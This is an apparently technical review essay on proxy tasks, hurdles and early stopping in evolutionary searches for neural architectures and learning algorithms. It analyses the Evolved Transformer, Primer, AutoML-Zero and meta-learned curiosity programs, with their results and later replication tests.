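Tournament selection directly compares candidates trained for 60,000 steps with candidates trained for 30,000, which gives the longer-trained ones an advantage. "The Evolved Transformer" argues that the comparison is still fair. The longer-trained candidate was above the hurdle at 30,000 steps and the other was at or below it, so the longer-trained one was ahead when both had trained equally. The argument assumes that fitness only rises during training and that no candidate overfits. A candidate that passed the hurdle and then got worse could rank below one that had failed.

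The assumption seems reasonable for this task. In a plot of one search, the candidates that earned extra steps form a separate band of higher scores, as expected if longer training helps. But even when the assumption holds, it only establishes which candidate was ahead after the shorter run, and the other might still have won after 300,000 steps.

Candidates that finished before a hurdle existed keep their short-run scores, which leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose an early candidate has a fitness of −1.55 after 30,000 steps, and the search then sets the hurdle at −1.60. A later candidate scores −1.58 after the same number of steps, clears the hurdle and reaches −1.50 with further training. It now beats the early candidate in every tournament, although it was behind at 30,000 steps. The same can happen each time the search adds a hurdle. The damage is probably limited, since a good early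 candidate may already have had children, which can train for longer if they clear the hurdles. In effect, keeping the old scores pushes older candidates out of the population, which Real and colleagues did on purpose in their image-classifier search.

### Hurdles against fixed training lengths

To test the method, So and colleagues ran each kind of search three times and trained the best candidate from each run for 300,000 steps. The searches with hurdles used 422 million training steps on average and 446 million at most. Each control search trained every candidate for the same length of time and could use up to 446 million steps.

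| Training per candidate | Candidates tested | Perplexity of the best one after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 to 180,000 steps, with hurdles | 6,000 | 4.50 ± 0.01 |
| 30,000 steps | 14,857 | 4.53 ± 0.07 |
| 180,000 steps | 2,477 | 4.58 ± 0.05 |
| 300,000 steps | 1,486 | 4.61 ± 0.02 |

The original Transformer, the starting point for all four kinds of search, scored 4.75 in the same setup. When the search with hurdles started from random networks instead, it reached 5.23, worse than the Transformer's score.

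The searches that trained every candidate for 300,000 steps avoided errors due to short training, but they did worst of the four because they could test so few candidates. They trailed the searches with hurdles by 0.11, which is several times the standard error of that difference. This is good evidence that hurdles beat full training at equal compute, even with only three runs of each.

The evidence that hurdles beat plain early stopping is much weaker. On average, searches with hurdles beat the 30,000-step searches by 0.03, less than the standard error of about 0.04. One of the 30,000-step searches found a better network than any search with hurdles did. Others found much worse ones, and the main advantage of hurdles in this experiment was their consistent results.

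So and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to using the 30,000-step score as the search objective. Evolution can then drift towards candidates that are strong only early in training, and nothing in the search would reveal it. They say that this was a chief reason for developing hurdles. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and some of the variation may be luck. The 180,000-step searches varied almost as much (0.05), although their candidates trained for 60 per cent of the full run.

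### The main search

The main search used 270 chips and longer stages. Every candidate trained for 60,000 steps, those above the first hurdle trained for 60,000 more, and those above the second trained for another 120,000. The search added a hurdle after every 5,000 candidates. It used 979 million steps to test about 15,000 candidates. Training all of them for 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion. After the search, So and colleagues trained the top 20 for the full 300,000 steps and named the best one the Evolved Transformer.

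More than 13,000 candidates never got past the first 60,000 steps. That initial stage took 900 million steps (15,000 × 60,000), which left 79 million, enough for at most about 1,300 candidates to continue. The first 5,000 candidates had no hurdle to pass, so no more than 13 per cent of the roughly 10,000 that faced one passed it. *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019), a blog post announcing the results, describes hurdles as ending the evaluation of a model that is "flagrantly bad". In practice they were stricter, because the hurdle was the average of a population that had already survived selection.

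The speed-up was 3.7. It could not have exceeded 4, because every candidate had to complete a quarter of the longest run before reaching the first hurdle. A much larger speed-up would have required an earlier hurdle, but very short tests had already proved unreliable in preliminary experiments.

So and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards candidates that become strong only late in training. They accept this because the compute saved on bad candidates improves the search as a whole, and they cite the equal-compute comparison as support. That comparison shows a net benefit over full training, but it doesn't measure how many good candidates the hurdles rejected. The paper reports no full-length runs of rejected candidates, which would show this.

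The search later became a standard example of AI research that uses a lot of computation. A 2019 estimate put it at 274,120 GPU-hours and 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, and *CE-NAS* (2024) still repeats those figures. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the emissions estimate was 88 times too high for Google. One reason was that the estimate did not account for the search's use of small models as a proxy for the larger ones that people would eventually train. At 10 hours per 300,000 steps, the search's 979 million steps come to about 32,600 chip-hours.

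### A gain that shrinks with size

All the candidates had 59 to 64 million parameters (adjustable weights), about the same as the standard Transformer. David So and colleagues then compared the Evolved Transformer with the standard one at other sizes. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human ones.

| Parameters (Transformer / Evolved) | BLEU, Transformer | BLEU, Evolved | Gain in BLEU | Reduction in perplexity |
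|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0M / 7.2M | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 11.6% |
| 45.8M / 47.9M | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 | 6.2% |
| 61.1M / 64.1M | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| 124.8M / 131.2M | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 4.3% |
| 210.4M / 221.7M | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 2.7% |

As model size increases, the gain in BLEU shrinks unevenly, while the reduction in perplexity shrinks at every step. On translation into French and Czech, the gain was 0.6 BLEU at about 60 million parameters and 0.1 at about 210 million. So and colleagues suggest that the larger models had begun to overfit, and expect more data or better tuning to help. They also point out that the 131-million-parameter Evolved Transformer slightly outperformed the largest Transformer while using 45 per cent less computation per pass.

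### Tests by other teams

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer, at 217 million parameters, had a slightly higher (worse) loss after pre-training than the standard model, 1.863 against 1.838. It did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (73.7 against about 71), but far worse at summarising news articles (10.8 against 17.8). On English–German translation, the task used in the search that produced it, it scored 26.58 BLEU against the standard model's 26.62.

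One possible reason is that Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every architecture, while the original comparison gave each of the two architectures its best learning-rate schedule. They argue that a useful change shouldn't depend on such tuning. Most of the changes that did help in their tests were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase they were using, whereas the Evolved Transformer came from a different one.

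Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, extended the comparison to models of more than two billion parameters. Their SuperGLUE scores were:

| Parameters (Transformer / Evolved) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16M / 19M | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| 60M / 79M | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| 223M / 218M | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| 738M / 1.0B | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.9B / 2.2B | 81.5 | 78.3 |

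The Evolved Transformer was ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at the others. The search used models of about 60 million parameters, a size at which the architecture still looked good. Even the lead at the two smallest sizes is doubtful, because the Evolved Transformer had more parameters at both and was behind at every size on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage.

Whether the Evolved Transformer was a false pass depends on the target task. It translated better than the Transformer after a full training run in the original code and at the original size, so the search worked for translation. But So's announcement described translation as "a proxy for sequence tasks in general", and the later results are mostly unfavourable for that broader target.

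### Counting steps instead of time

In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) tested the Evolved Transformer as a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. They measured how much compute it and the standard Transformer needed to reach the same quality. With 38 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer was 1.23 times as efficient as the standard model. With 110 million, it was slightly less efficient, at 0.89 times in a shorter comparison and 0.98 times in a longer one.

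The larger version still learned more per step, reaching a perplexity of 19.37 after a million steps, against 19.82 for the standard Transformer. But its steps took longer, so it completed only 668,000 in the time the standard model took to complete a million.

The 2019 search gave no advantage to fast candidates, because it allotted training in steps and limited parameters, not time. The mutation with the largest effect on its own was repeating the decoder's group of layers four times instead of three. Added to the standard Transformer, this change lowered perplexity from 4.75 to 4.62, nearly half of the Evolved Transformer's total gain. It would also have raised the standard model's size to 69.6 million parameters, above the limit of 64.1 million. Evolution combined it with changes that saved parameters, although some of these changes made the network slightly worse. The resulting network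 was deeper and slower to run, even though it needed slightly fewer arithmetic operations.

Other assessments from Google are more positive. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer matches the Transformer's quality about 1.3 times faster. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using it for the chatbot Meena avoided emissions of 48.5 tonnes. The Evolved Transformer's benefit seems to vary a good deal with the task, model size and code.

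### Primer

For their own search, So, Mańke and colleagues gave each candidate a fixed amount of training time, so a slow candidate completed fewer steps and had to learn more from each one to compete. Candidates were small programs built from basic operations such as adding, squaring and multiplying matrices. The researchers wanted the best language model after 24 hours of training on one chip, and they trained candidates for at most 7 hours during the search.

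The search had four hurdles, after roughly 14, 41, 95 and 203 minutes of training, and the top half of the candidates passed each one. Each stage was twice as long as the one before and had half as many candidates, so all five stages used the same compute. If the first stage takes one unit of time, a full run takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, while the average candidate uses 5, which is a speed-up of 6.2. Cutting the full run from 24 hours to 7 raises the speed-up to about 21. A fifth hurdle would have put the first test at under ten minutes, which the team found too noisy.

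"The Evolved Transformer" justifies the choice of 7 hours by reporting that a standard Transformer gets within 90 per cent of its 24-hour perplexity by then. Because this covers only one architecture, it doesn't show that different candidates keep their order between 7 and 24 hours. The paper's other evidence is that median fitness rose during the search at every training length, including among candidates stopped at the first hurdle. This suggests that early and late performance improved together, but it doesn't measure rank correlation or false rejections.

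After about 25,000 candidates, the team retrained the top 100 and chose a winner, Primer. They then tested its changes one at a time in two codebases, adding each to a standard Transformer and removing each from Primer. Several had helped only under the conditions of the search:

- A wider middle layer improved models of about 35 million parameters dramatically but was less effective in larger ones.
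- A set of learned multipliers in the attention mechanism worked only on texts of a fixed length, which the search task happened to use.
- Sharing weights between two parts of the attention mechanism generally made results worse.

A few other changes, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, had no effect. Two changes helped consistently: squaring the output of the network's ReLU activation function, a simple non-linear step, and adding small convolutions to the attention mechanism to mix information from neighbouring positions. Testing the winner's changes separately made it possible to remove features that had passed the proxy task but weren't useful elsewhere.

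Primer kept its advantage in larger models. It needed 1.7 to 1.9 times less compute than the standard Transformer at 110 million parameters, and about 3 times less at 1.9 billion. At 537 million, it needed 4.2 times less than an older model, T5, and 2 times less than a version of T5 with known improvements. The team warn that training the baseline for longer than necessary can inflate such ratios, and say they copied T5's published training setup to avoid this. In a different kind of language model, which fills gaps in text, Primer's two main changes did only about as well as the known improvements.

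Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested the squared activation but not the convolutions or the Evolved Transformer. Their baseline already used SwiGLU, a better activation function than the one Primer's search started from. At 1.2 billion parameters, squaring raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant after correction for the number of changes tested. At 3 billion, it raised accuracy from 49.9 to 50.8 per cent. That result comes from one run of each model, and all seven promising changes that completed training at that size beat the same baseline run by at least as much, so the baseline run may have scored low by chance.

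## AutoML-Zero: small image tasks and a hurdle that moves with the population

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real and colleagues at Google, started from empty programs, whereas the search behind the Evolved Transformer started from a strong human design. Its search had to find a whole learning algorithm, including the model, its initial weights and the rule for updating them.

Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Predict takes one example and writes a prediction to a fixed place in the memory. Learn then receives the correct label and can change the memory. Training alternates Predict and Learn over the examples. Predict then runs alone on validation examples to measure accuracy, and a candidate's score is its median accuracy over several tasks. The functions use 65 basic operations, such as addition, sine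 and matrix multiplication, which the team chose by imagining a school curriculum that stops before calculus. The operations exclude derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from simpler operations.

Working programs are very rare in this space. Real and colleagues generated random programs for linear regression on eight features, and only one in $10^{7.4}$, or about 25 million, did at least as well as a hand-written learner. They had deliberately made the space easier by including only the necessary operations and fixing the program lengths at those of a known solution. Acceptable programs for the hardest of four such regression problems were as rare as one in $10^{12}$. Evolution found solutions five times as often as random search on plain linear regression, and its measured advantage reached tens of thousands of times.

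A search with such odds needs an enormous number of tests. The 2018 search for image classifiers trained 20,000 networks. In an entry for a prize in evolutionary computation, Real, Liang and colleagues put the number of programs in a single AutoML-Zero experiment at a trillion. Very small proxy tasks, a check for duplicates and a hurdle let them test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core.

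### Shrinking the images at random

The target task was to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, using all 3,072 numbers in each image. The ten classes form 45 pairs. AutoML-Zero used 36 pairs for the search and the other 9 to choose among the programs found by different runs. For each pair, it drew 100 random matrices, each reducing an image to a short list of features. This gave 3,600 search tasks and 900 selection tasks, each with 8,000 training and 2,000 validation examples available. To add variety, some of the search processes worked on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

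Cutting the number of features from 3,072 to 16, a factor of 192, cuts the multiplications in a matrix-vector product from 9.4 million to 256, a factor of about 37,000. Every vector in a program's memory has one entry per feature and the matrices are square, so the number of entries in a matrix is the square of the number of features.

The random matrix also mixes every pixel into every feature, which destroys information about which pixels were neighbours. An algorithm that relied on this information, as convolutional networks do, would have no advantage on the proxy tasks and could be wrongly rejected. The loss made little difference in this search because the available operations could not express a convolution.

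The selection tasks use new pairs of classes, so they can expose a program that works only on particular classes. Some of the evolved programs worked only with a small number of features, which the selection tasks can't reveal because they are as small as the search tasks.

### Recognising programs already tested

Many mutations change a program's code without changing what it does. For example, one may add an instruction that writes to a memory address no other instruction reads. To avoid testing the same algorithm again, the search first trains each new program for 10 steps and runs it on 10 validation examples. It truncates the 20 resulting predictions and combines them into a single number, the program's fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 in storage, the search reuses the stored accuracy. The new program still joins the population, because its unused code may affect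 its predictions after another mutation.

Real and colleagues call this functional equivalence checking and report that it made the search four times faster. Since 20 steps take almost no time compared with a full evaluation, a fourfold gain implies that about three quarters of the proposed programs were repeats. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, reports consistent results: more than half of the candidates were repeats in every experiment they checked, and the speed gains ranged from 2 to 10 times.

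A hurdle drops candidates after a partial test, whereas the fingerprint check gives a repeated program the score from the full evaluation of the earlier copy. Gillard and colleagues point out that the check does not change which candidates the search proposes if evaluations run one at a time and contain no randomness, and no two different programs share a fingerprint.

Evaluations are usually noisy in practice, so stored scores can mislead the search. If a program scores too high or too low in its one evaluation, every equivalent program that appears later gets the same score. Removing the oldest member of the population then gives less protection against noise, because a functionally identical child doesn't get its own training run. Gillard and colleagues suggest evaluating repeats again and averaging the scores, which improved results in a preliminary test. They also found that the simple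 version, without repeat evaluations, still helped when noise was moderate.

They recommend a short trial in which the search evaluates repeats in full anyway and compares the new score with the stored one. A similar audit of the programs that AutoML-Zero's hurdle stopped would reveal false rejections, but the paper does not report one.

Gillard and colleagues also write that the 2020 study's better final results could not be attributed to the duplicate check, because the study did not control for overfitting. This criticism is a little puzzling, since the 2020 ablation does report accuracy on unseen tasks. The 2023 comparison re-evaluated the discovered algorithms on unseen data, and the check still helped.

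### A rolling hurdle

In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues kept updating the hurdle to the 75th percentile of the unique accuracies in the current population. The Evolved Transformer's hurdles stayed fixed once the search had set them. A fixed hurdle would work badly for a population that starts with empty programs, because a threshold that is hard to pass in the first hour would soon let almost every program through.

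Counting each unique accuracy once keeps a successful family of programs from raising the hurdle to its own level, which leaves some room for different designs that are not yet as good. Suppose that 60 of the 100 programs in a population are variants of one algorithm and share the top accuracy, while the other 40 have 40 different, lower accuracies. The 75th percentile of all 100 scores is the top accuracy, so a new program would have to equal the best one to pass. But there are only 41 distinct accuracies, and their 75th percentile is the 31st from the bottom, so a program can pass with ten other accuracies still above its own.

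The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the savings. Its supplement says that the hurdle consistently saved 75 per cent of the compute, which is a fourfold speed-up. The main text says that hurdles increased throughput by a further factor of five, which would be a saving of 80 per cent. By the speed-up formula, a pass rate of 25 per cent limits the speed-up to fourfold, even if the early test takes no compute. If the early test takes 5 per cent of the compute of a full evaluation, the speed-up is 3.3-fold.

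The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the 25 per cent describes the accuracies already in the population, not those of new programs. Random changes to a working program probably do more harm than good, so fewer than a quarter of the new programs may reach the hurdle. If the early test used 5 per cent of the full compute, a fivefold gain would need a pass rate of 15 per cent. One figure may also measure compute while the other measures programs per second. The description of the hurdle doesn't give the actual pass rate or the length of training before the cut.

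### What the ablation supports

The team tested its improvements by adding them to the search one at a time, with hurdles last. A run counted as a success if its best program was more accurate on unseen small CIFAR-10 tasks than a plain neural network, which scored 0.750. The runs used a simplified set of operations and 16 features. Each margin in the table is two standard errors.

| Processes | Runs per setting | Successes without hurdles | Successes with hurdles | Best accuracy without | Best accuracy with |
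|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.27 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 0.729 ± 0.008 | 0.738 ± 0.008 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.710 ± 0.002 | 0.714 ± 0.003 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.704 ± 0.001 | 0.705 ± 0.001 |

With 1,000 processes, successes rose from 8 of 30 runs to 16 of 30. The intervals for the two success rates, 0.11 to 0.43 and 0.35 to 0.71, overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference. The difference is 0.27 ± 0.24, which only just excludes zero, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06. With 100 processes, successes rose from 2 to 10, which is slightly stronger evidence (p = 0.03). Either result could be luck, but it is less likely that both are.

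Hurdles therefore probably helped at the two larger scales, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. With 10 processes, no run succeeded with or without hurdles, so the success rate can't show whether they helped, and the small rise in accuracy is within the margins of error. For comparison, increasing the number of processes from 100 to 1,000 without hurdles raised the success rate from 0.02 to 0.27.

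As with the Evolved Transformer, the comparison at equal compute shows the hurdle's net effect but not how many good programs it rejected. The team added hurdles only on top of the other improvements, so the table doesn't show how hurdles would affect a search without a duplicate check.

### How the search tasks shaped the algorithms

An experiment with artificial data showed the effect of the proxy tasks most clearly. The team labelled random examples with a "teacher", a two-layer neural network with random weights, and searched for a program that reproduced the labels. They limited the search to the operations a two-layer network needs.

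When the search used a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's prediction formula and wrote the weights into the program as constants. Such a program scores almost perfectly on that task but is useless on any other, because it doesn't learn. No set of constants could fit 100 teachers with different weights, so when the search used that many, evolution produced a program that started from small random weights and learned by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. The paper reports only one such experiment, but the result is convincing because the reason for it is simple.

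The choice of image tasks had a similar effect. In the ablation without hurdles, a search that divided its processes equally between CIFAR-10 and MNIST succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, while a search that used only MNIST succeeded in none of 30, although each run judged its candidates on many different pairs of digits. Using many proxy tasks is evidently not enough if they all come from a dataset that differs from the target.

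In another set of experiments, Real and colleagues started every search from a working two-layer network and changed the training conditions. They compared 30 searches under each new condition with 30 controls:

- **Short training.** When programs trained for 10 passes through the data instead of 100, learning-rate decay evolved in 30 of 30 searches, against 3 of 30 controls. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and decay means that it shrinks during training.
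- **Little data.** When programs had 80 training examples instead of 800, noise injection evolved in 8 of 30 searches and in none of the controls. The programs added random numbers inside the network before its ReLU step, which can reduce overfitting.

In the published example of decay, the program replaces its learning rate with its own arctangent after every example. The rate starts at 0.37. Since the arctangent of a small number $x$ is roughly $x - x^3/3$, the rate after $n$ examples is about

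$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.37^2 + 2n/3}}$$

It falls to 0.12 after 100 examples and to 0.014 by the end of the 8,000-example run. The steps start large and get smaller, as in the best schedule of the valley example.

In a blog post about the work, Real and colleagues present these results as a way to guide the search, in which the researcher sets up the "habitat" and receives an algorithm suited to it. This is useful when the target task itself has little data or training time. The results also point to a risk in shortening training only to save compute, because a 10-pass proxy can fill the population with algorithms adapted to 10 passes. The experiments didn't test the adapted algorithms under the control conditions, so they show that the proxy changes the design but not how much accuracy is lost when training conditions differ from the proxy's.

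### Hyperparameter coupling

Some evolved programs set the learning rate to the norm (the length) of a vector in their memory. This norm happened to be close to the best learning rate on the search tasks. With more features, the norm changed and accuracy could drop dramatically. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling.

A linear model shows how bad the mismatch can be. Suppose the program updates its weights $w$ after each example $x$ by adding $\alpha e x$, where $e$ is the error and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The new error on the same example is

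$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha \lVert x \rVert^2)\,e$$

If the features are scaled to variance 1, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is about equal to the number of features. If there are 16 features and the vector that supplies the learning rate has entries of about 0.01, its norm is $0.01 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.04$. The bracket is then $1 - 0.04 \times 16 = 0.36$, so each update removes 64 per cent of the error.

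With 3,072 features, the norm rises to 0.55, and the bracket becomes $1 - 0.55 \times 3{,}072$, or about −1,700. Every update multiplies the error by that factor, so training fails. The learning rate needed to be 192 times smaller than before, but the program's rate is 14 times larger.

Ordinary tuning can't repair this, because it adjusts only constants and a coupled learning rate isn't one. Before the full-size test, the team tuned every constant in a program by multiplying it by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000. To fix the coupling, they had to read the evolved code, find the instruction responsible and replace it with a constant. In the example, 0.04 replaces the norm. Tuning can then divide it by 192 to get 0.0002, which brings the bracket back to 0.36. Real and colleagues report that such repairs recovered the lost performance.

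Unless it is corrected, a coupled program is a false pass, because it does well on both the search tasks and the selection tasks, which are equally small. The rest of the algorithm may be good, but a search that automatically tested such programs at full size would reject it because of one instruction. Only a person reading the code could tell whether the rest was good. The team describe this work as time-consuming, and it is feasible for a few finalists but not for a trillion candidates.

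When the searches in the same paper used all ten CIFAR-10 classes instead of pairs, 24 of 30 produced programs that computed the learning rate from the mean of the network's weights, compared with none of the 30 controls. Real and colleagues don't know why this helps. The result may involve coupling, although they don't say so, because a rate computed this way could easily stop working if the weights had a different typical size.

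### Transfer to full-size images

The main experiment ran 20 searches with the wider set of operations. In 13 of them, the resulting program beat a two-layer neural network on the selection tasks. The team took the best program, tuned its three constants on full-size images and tested it on CIFAR-10 images that neither the search nor the tuning had used. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much compute for tuning as they had used to discover and tune the evolved program.

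| Dataset (pairs of classes) | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the algorithm beats the neural network by 1.84 percentage points, while accuracies vary by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between repeated runs. The search on small tasks therefore found an algorithm that works with at least 12 times as many features as in the search, and on three image datasets that the search never used.

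To find out why the algorithm works, the team removed parts of the program, retuned the constants each time and measured the loss in accuracy. Four parts improved accuracy. Summing the weights from all training steps and predicting with the sum added 4.11 percentage points, multiplying two versions of the input together through the weight matrix added 1.46, scaling each gradient to unit length added 1.20, and putting noise in the input added 0.16. Scaling the gradient may also have helped the algorithm transfer to larger images, because it stops the size of an update from growing with the number of features.

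The most valuable part of the program depends on Learn running during training but not during validation. At the end of Predict, the program replaces its current weights with the accumulated sum, and at the start of Learn it restores them. The replacement has no effect during training, because the two functions alternate, but during validation every prediction after the first uses the sum. Evolution had found a version of weight averaging, which is a legitimate technique, but an evaluation procedure that treats training and validation differently could also reward code that is useless outside the test.

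The comparison is limited because the neural network is simple and the search space excluded techniques such as convolution, which are crucial to the best image classifiers. The paper also reports full-size results only for the winner, so readers cannot calculate the rank correlation between scores on small and full-size images or the rate of false passes. Real and colleagues called the work preliminary and said that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

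### Later work

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, used the same approach to evolve control programs for a simulated four-legged robot. The programs had to keep the robot walking after one of its legs suddenly went limp, and they succeeded where two kinds of neural network failed. The team ran the search in a realistic simulator of an actual robot rather than on small proxy tasks.

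A robot can avoid falling by standing still, and programs that did so stayed in the population without contributing to progress. Kelly and colleagues therefore set both parts of the score, for walking and for staying upright, to zero if a robot survived for more than 400 time steps but earned a walking reward below 50. Because the realistic simulator was slow, they also built a problem that needed less computation, balancing a pole on a cart while the physics changes, to study how the programs adapt.

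*RecRSI* (2026), a paper about discovering recommendation algorithms, places AutoML-Zero at the start of a line of work that continues with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write candidate programs.

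## Curiosity programs filtered in a grid world

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and reward. When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one to learn from. A common remedy is to give the agent an extra reward, known as curiosity or intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues at MIT searched for programs that compute this extra reward. The agent's learning algorithm stayed the same, so each candidate was only a curiosity program. The team wanted programs that work in very different environments, from image-based games to robot control, but tested most candidates only in a small grid world.

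AutoML-Zero's proxy tasks were smaller versions of its target task, but the grid world differs from the later environments in its observations, available actions and rewards.

### What a candidate looks like

Each program combines up to seven operations. According to MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms*, they come from a list of nearly three dozen, including small neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups.

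The language can express several published methods, such as random network distillation (RND). In RND, two neural networks receive the agent's new state. One keeps its random initial weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's output. The difference between the two outputs is the curiosity reward. It is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent returns to them, which encourages the agent to explore new ones.

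The operations adapt to the environment. A network that reads the agent's state becomes a convolutional network if the state is an image and a fully connected one if it is a list of numbers. The same program can therefore run in a grid world and on a simulated robot.

### The filters in order

The search runs two checks on the programs before any training. The first removes duplicates, which it finds by comparing the programs' outputs on the same data, much as AutoML-Zero did. The draft of *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* submitted for review states that this can occasionally remove a program that isn't an exact duplicate, but that a very similar one stays in the search. The second check removes programs whose internal training goal a network could meet without using the data. For example, if the goal is to make $|NN_\theta(s)|^2$ small, the network can output zero for every state $s$.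 About 52,000 programs passed both checks.

The search then predicts each program's score by counting how often the program uses each operation and averaging the scores of the 10 tested programs with the most similar counts. This ignores how the operations connect, so two programs with the same operations in a different arrangement get the same prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.54 on held-out programs. The search tested the program with the best prediction nine times out of ten and otherwise picked one at random.

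The team stopped after 26,000 programs, half of the total. From earlier results, they estimated that this would find 88 per cent of the top 1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a random order. The predictor would therefore wrongly reject about 12 per cent of the best programs, judged only by their grid-world score. The normal model of hurdles predicts that about 95 per cent would be found at a correlation of 0.54, but it assumes that the predictor has all its training data from the start.

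Early stopping applies within each grid-world test. Each of four machines searched a quarter of the programs and kept a list of its best 625 so far. After every episode, it stopped a program if

$$\text{mean}_{\text{program}} \le \text{mean}_{\text{top 625}} - 2\,\text{std}_{\text{top 625}} - \text{std}_{\text{program}}$$

with all the means taken at the same step of training. Suppose that the top 625 had visited 150 cells on average by that step, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the uncertainty in the new program's mean is 10. The machine then stops the program if its mean is 100 or less. A program with erratic results gets more leeway because its own uncertainty lowers the cutoff. The cutoff also rises as better programs join the list, so testing promising programs first makes it stricter sooner.

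The rule is fairly lenient. If the scores of the top 625 are roughly normally distributed, only about 2 per cent of them are more than two standard deviations below their own average. But the rule can still stop a program that scores poorly at first and would have done well later.

After the grid world, the remaining programs went on to longer runs:

| Stage | Programs | Steps per run | Trials per program |
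|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the checks that need no run | about 52,000 | – | – |
| Grid world | 26,000 | 2,500 | up to 5 |
| Lunar lander / acrobot | 2,000 | 37,500 / 50,000 | 2 |
| Ant and hopper | 16 | 500,000 | 2 |

In lunar lander the agent lands a spacecraft, and in acrobot it swings up a two-part arm. Ant and hopper are simulated walking robots. The grid-world phase ran for 10 hours on 32 GPUs (13 GPU-days), or about 44 seconds of GPU time per program.

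Alet and colleagues compare their approach to successive halving, but they did not use lunar lander or acrobot to eliminate any programs. The final 16 were the top scorers in the grid world, which was therefore a hurdle for the 2,000 and a proxy objective for the 16. Relying on the grid world makes the choice of the 16 more vulnerable to flaws in its score. It also makes the later results better evidence, because the harder environments had almost no influence on which programs the search chose.

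### Two designs in sixteen programs

The grid world is an image of a room, and the agent can move forward or turn left or right. A program's score is the number of distinct cells the agent visits over its lifetime, so there is no outside reward to combine with the curiosity reward. Most programs did about equally badly, but roughly 0.5 per cent (about a hundred programs, according to MIT News) did significantly better.

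Thirteen of the top 16 were versions of a single algorithm, which the team called Fast Action-Space Transition (FAST). It trains one network to predict the agent's action from its state and pays the reward

$$i_t = \lVert NN_\theta(s_{t+1}) - NN_\theta(s_t) \rVert$$

where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after the action. The agent earns a large reward for moving to a state where the network predicts a very different action. Schneider, Alet and colleagues, in *Effective, interpretable algorithms for curiosity automatically discovered by evolutionary search*, suggest two reasons why this encourages exploration. In new regions the poorly trained network makes noisy predictions, which produce rewards. In familiar regions the agent earns rewards by moving between states that call for different actions.

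The other three were versions of cycle-consistency intrinsic motivation, a more complicated algorithm with three networks. The tests on ant and hopper therefore compared published methods with two designs, not 16 independent ones.

### Transfer to harder environments

Curiosity alone is not enough in most environments. In lunar lander and acrobot, reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the curiosity reward, so an agent that seeks only this reward learns to avoid the goal. Schneider and colleagues report that such agents do very poorly. The harder environments thus need a rule for combining the curiosity reward $i_t$ with the environment's own reward $r_t$. A separate search through 2,500 candidate rules found

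$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1 + i_t - t/T)\, i_t + (t/T)\, r_t}{1 + i_t}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. At the start this equals $i_t$. At the end it is close to $r_t$, provided that $i_t$ has become small.

The team ran the top 2,000 grid-world programs with this rule and found what they call a good correlation between grid-world scores and scores in both new environments. The paper plots the results but gives no correlation coefficient. Among programs that scored above 400 in the grid world, more than 90 per cent also did well on lunar lander and on acrobot. The cutoff of 400 is the lowest score that was significantly good, although the draft put it at 370.

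If "did well" is a fair standard, fewer than 10 per cent of the programs scoring above 400 were false passes in either environment. But the paper doesn't report what share of the programs below 400 did well. The grid-world score would be an excellent filter if that share was 10 per cent, but would add little information if it was 80 per cent.

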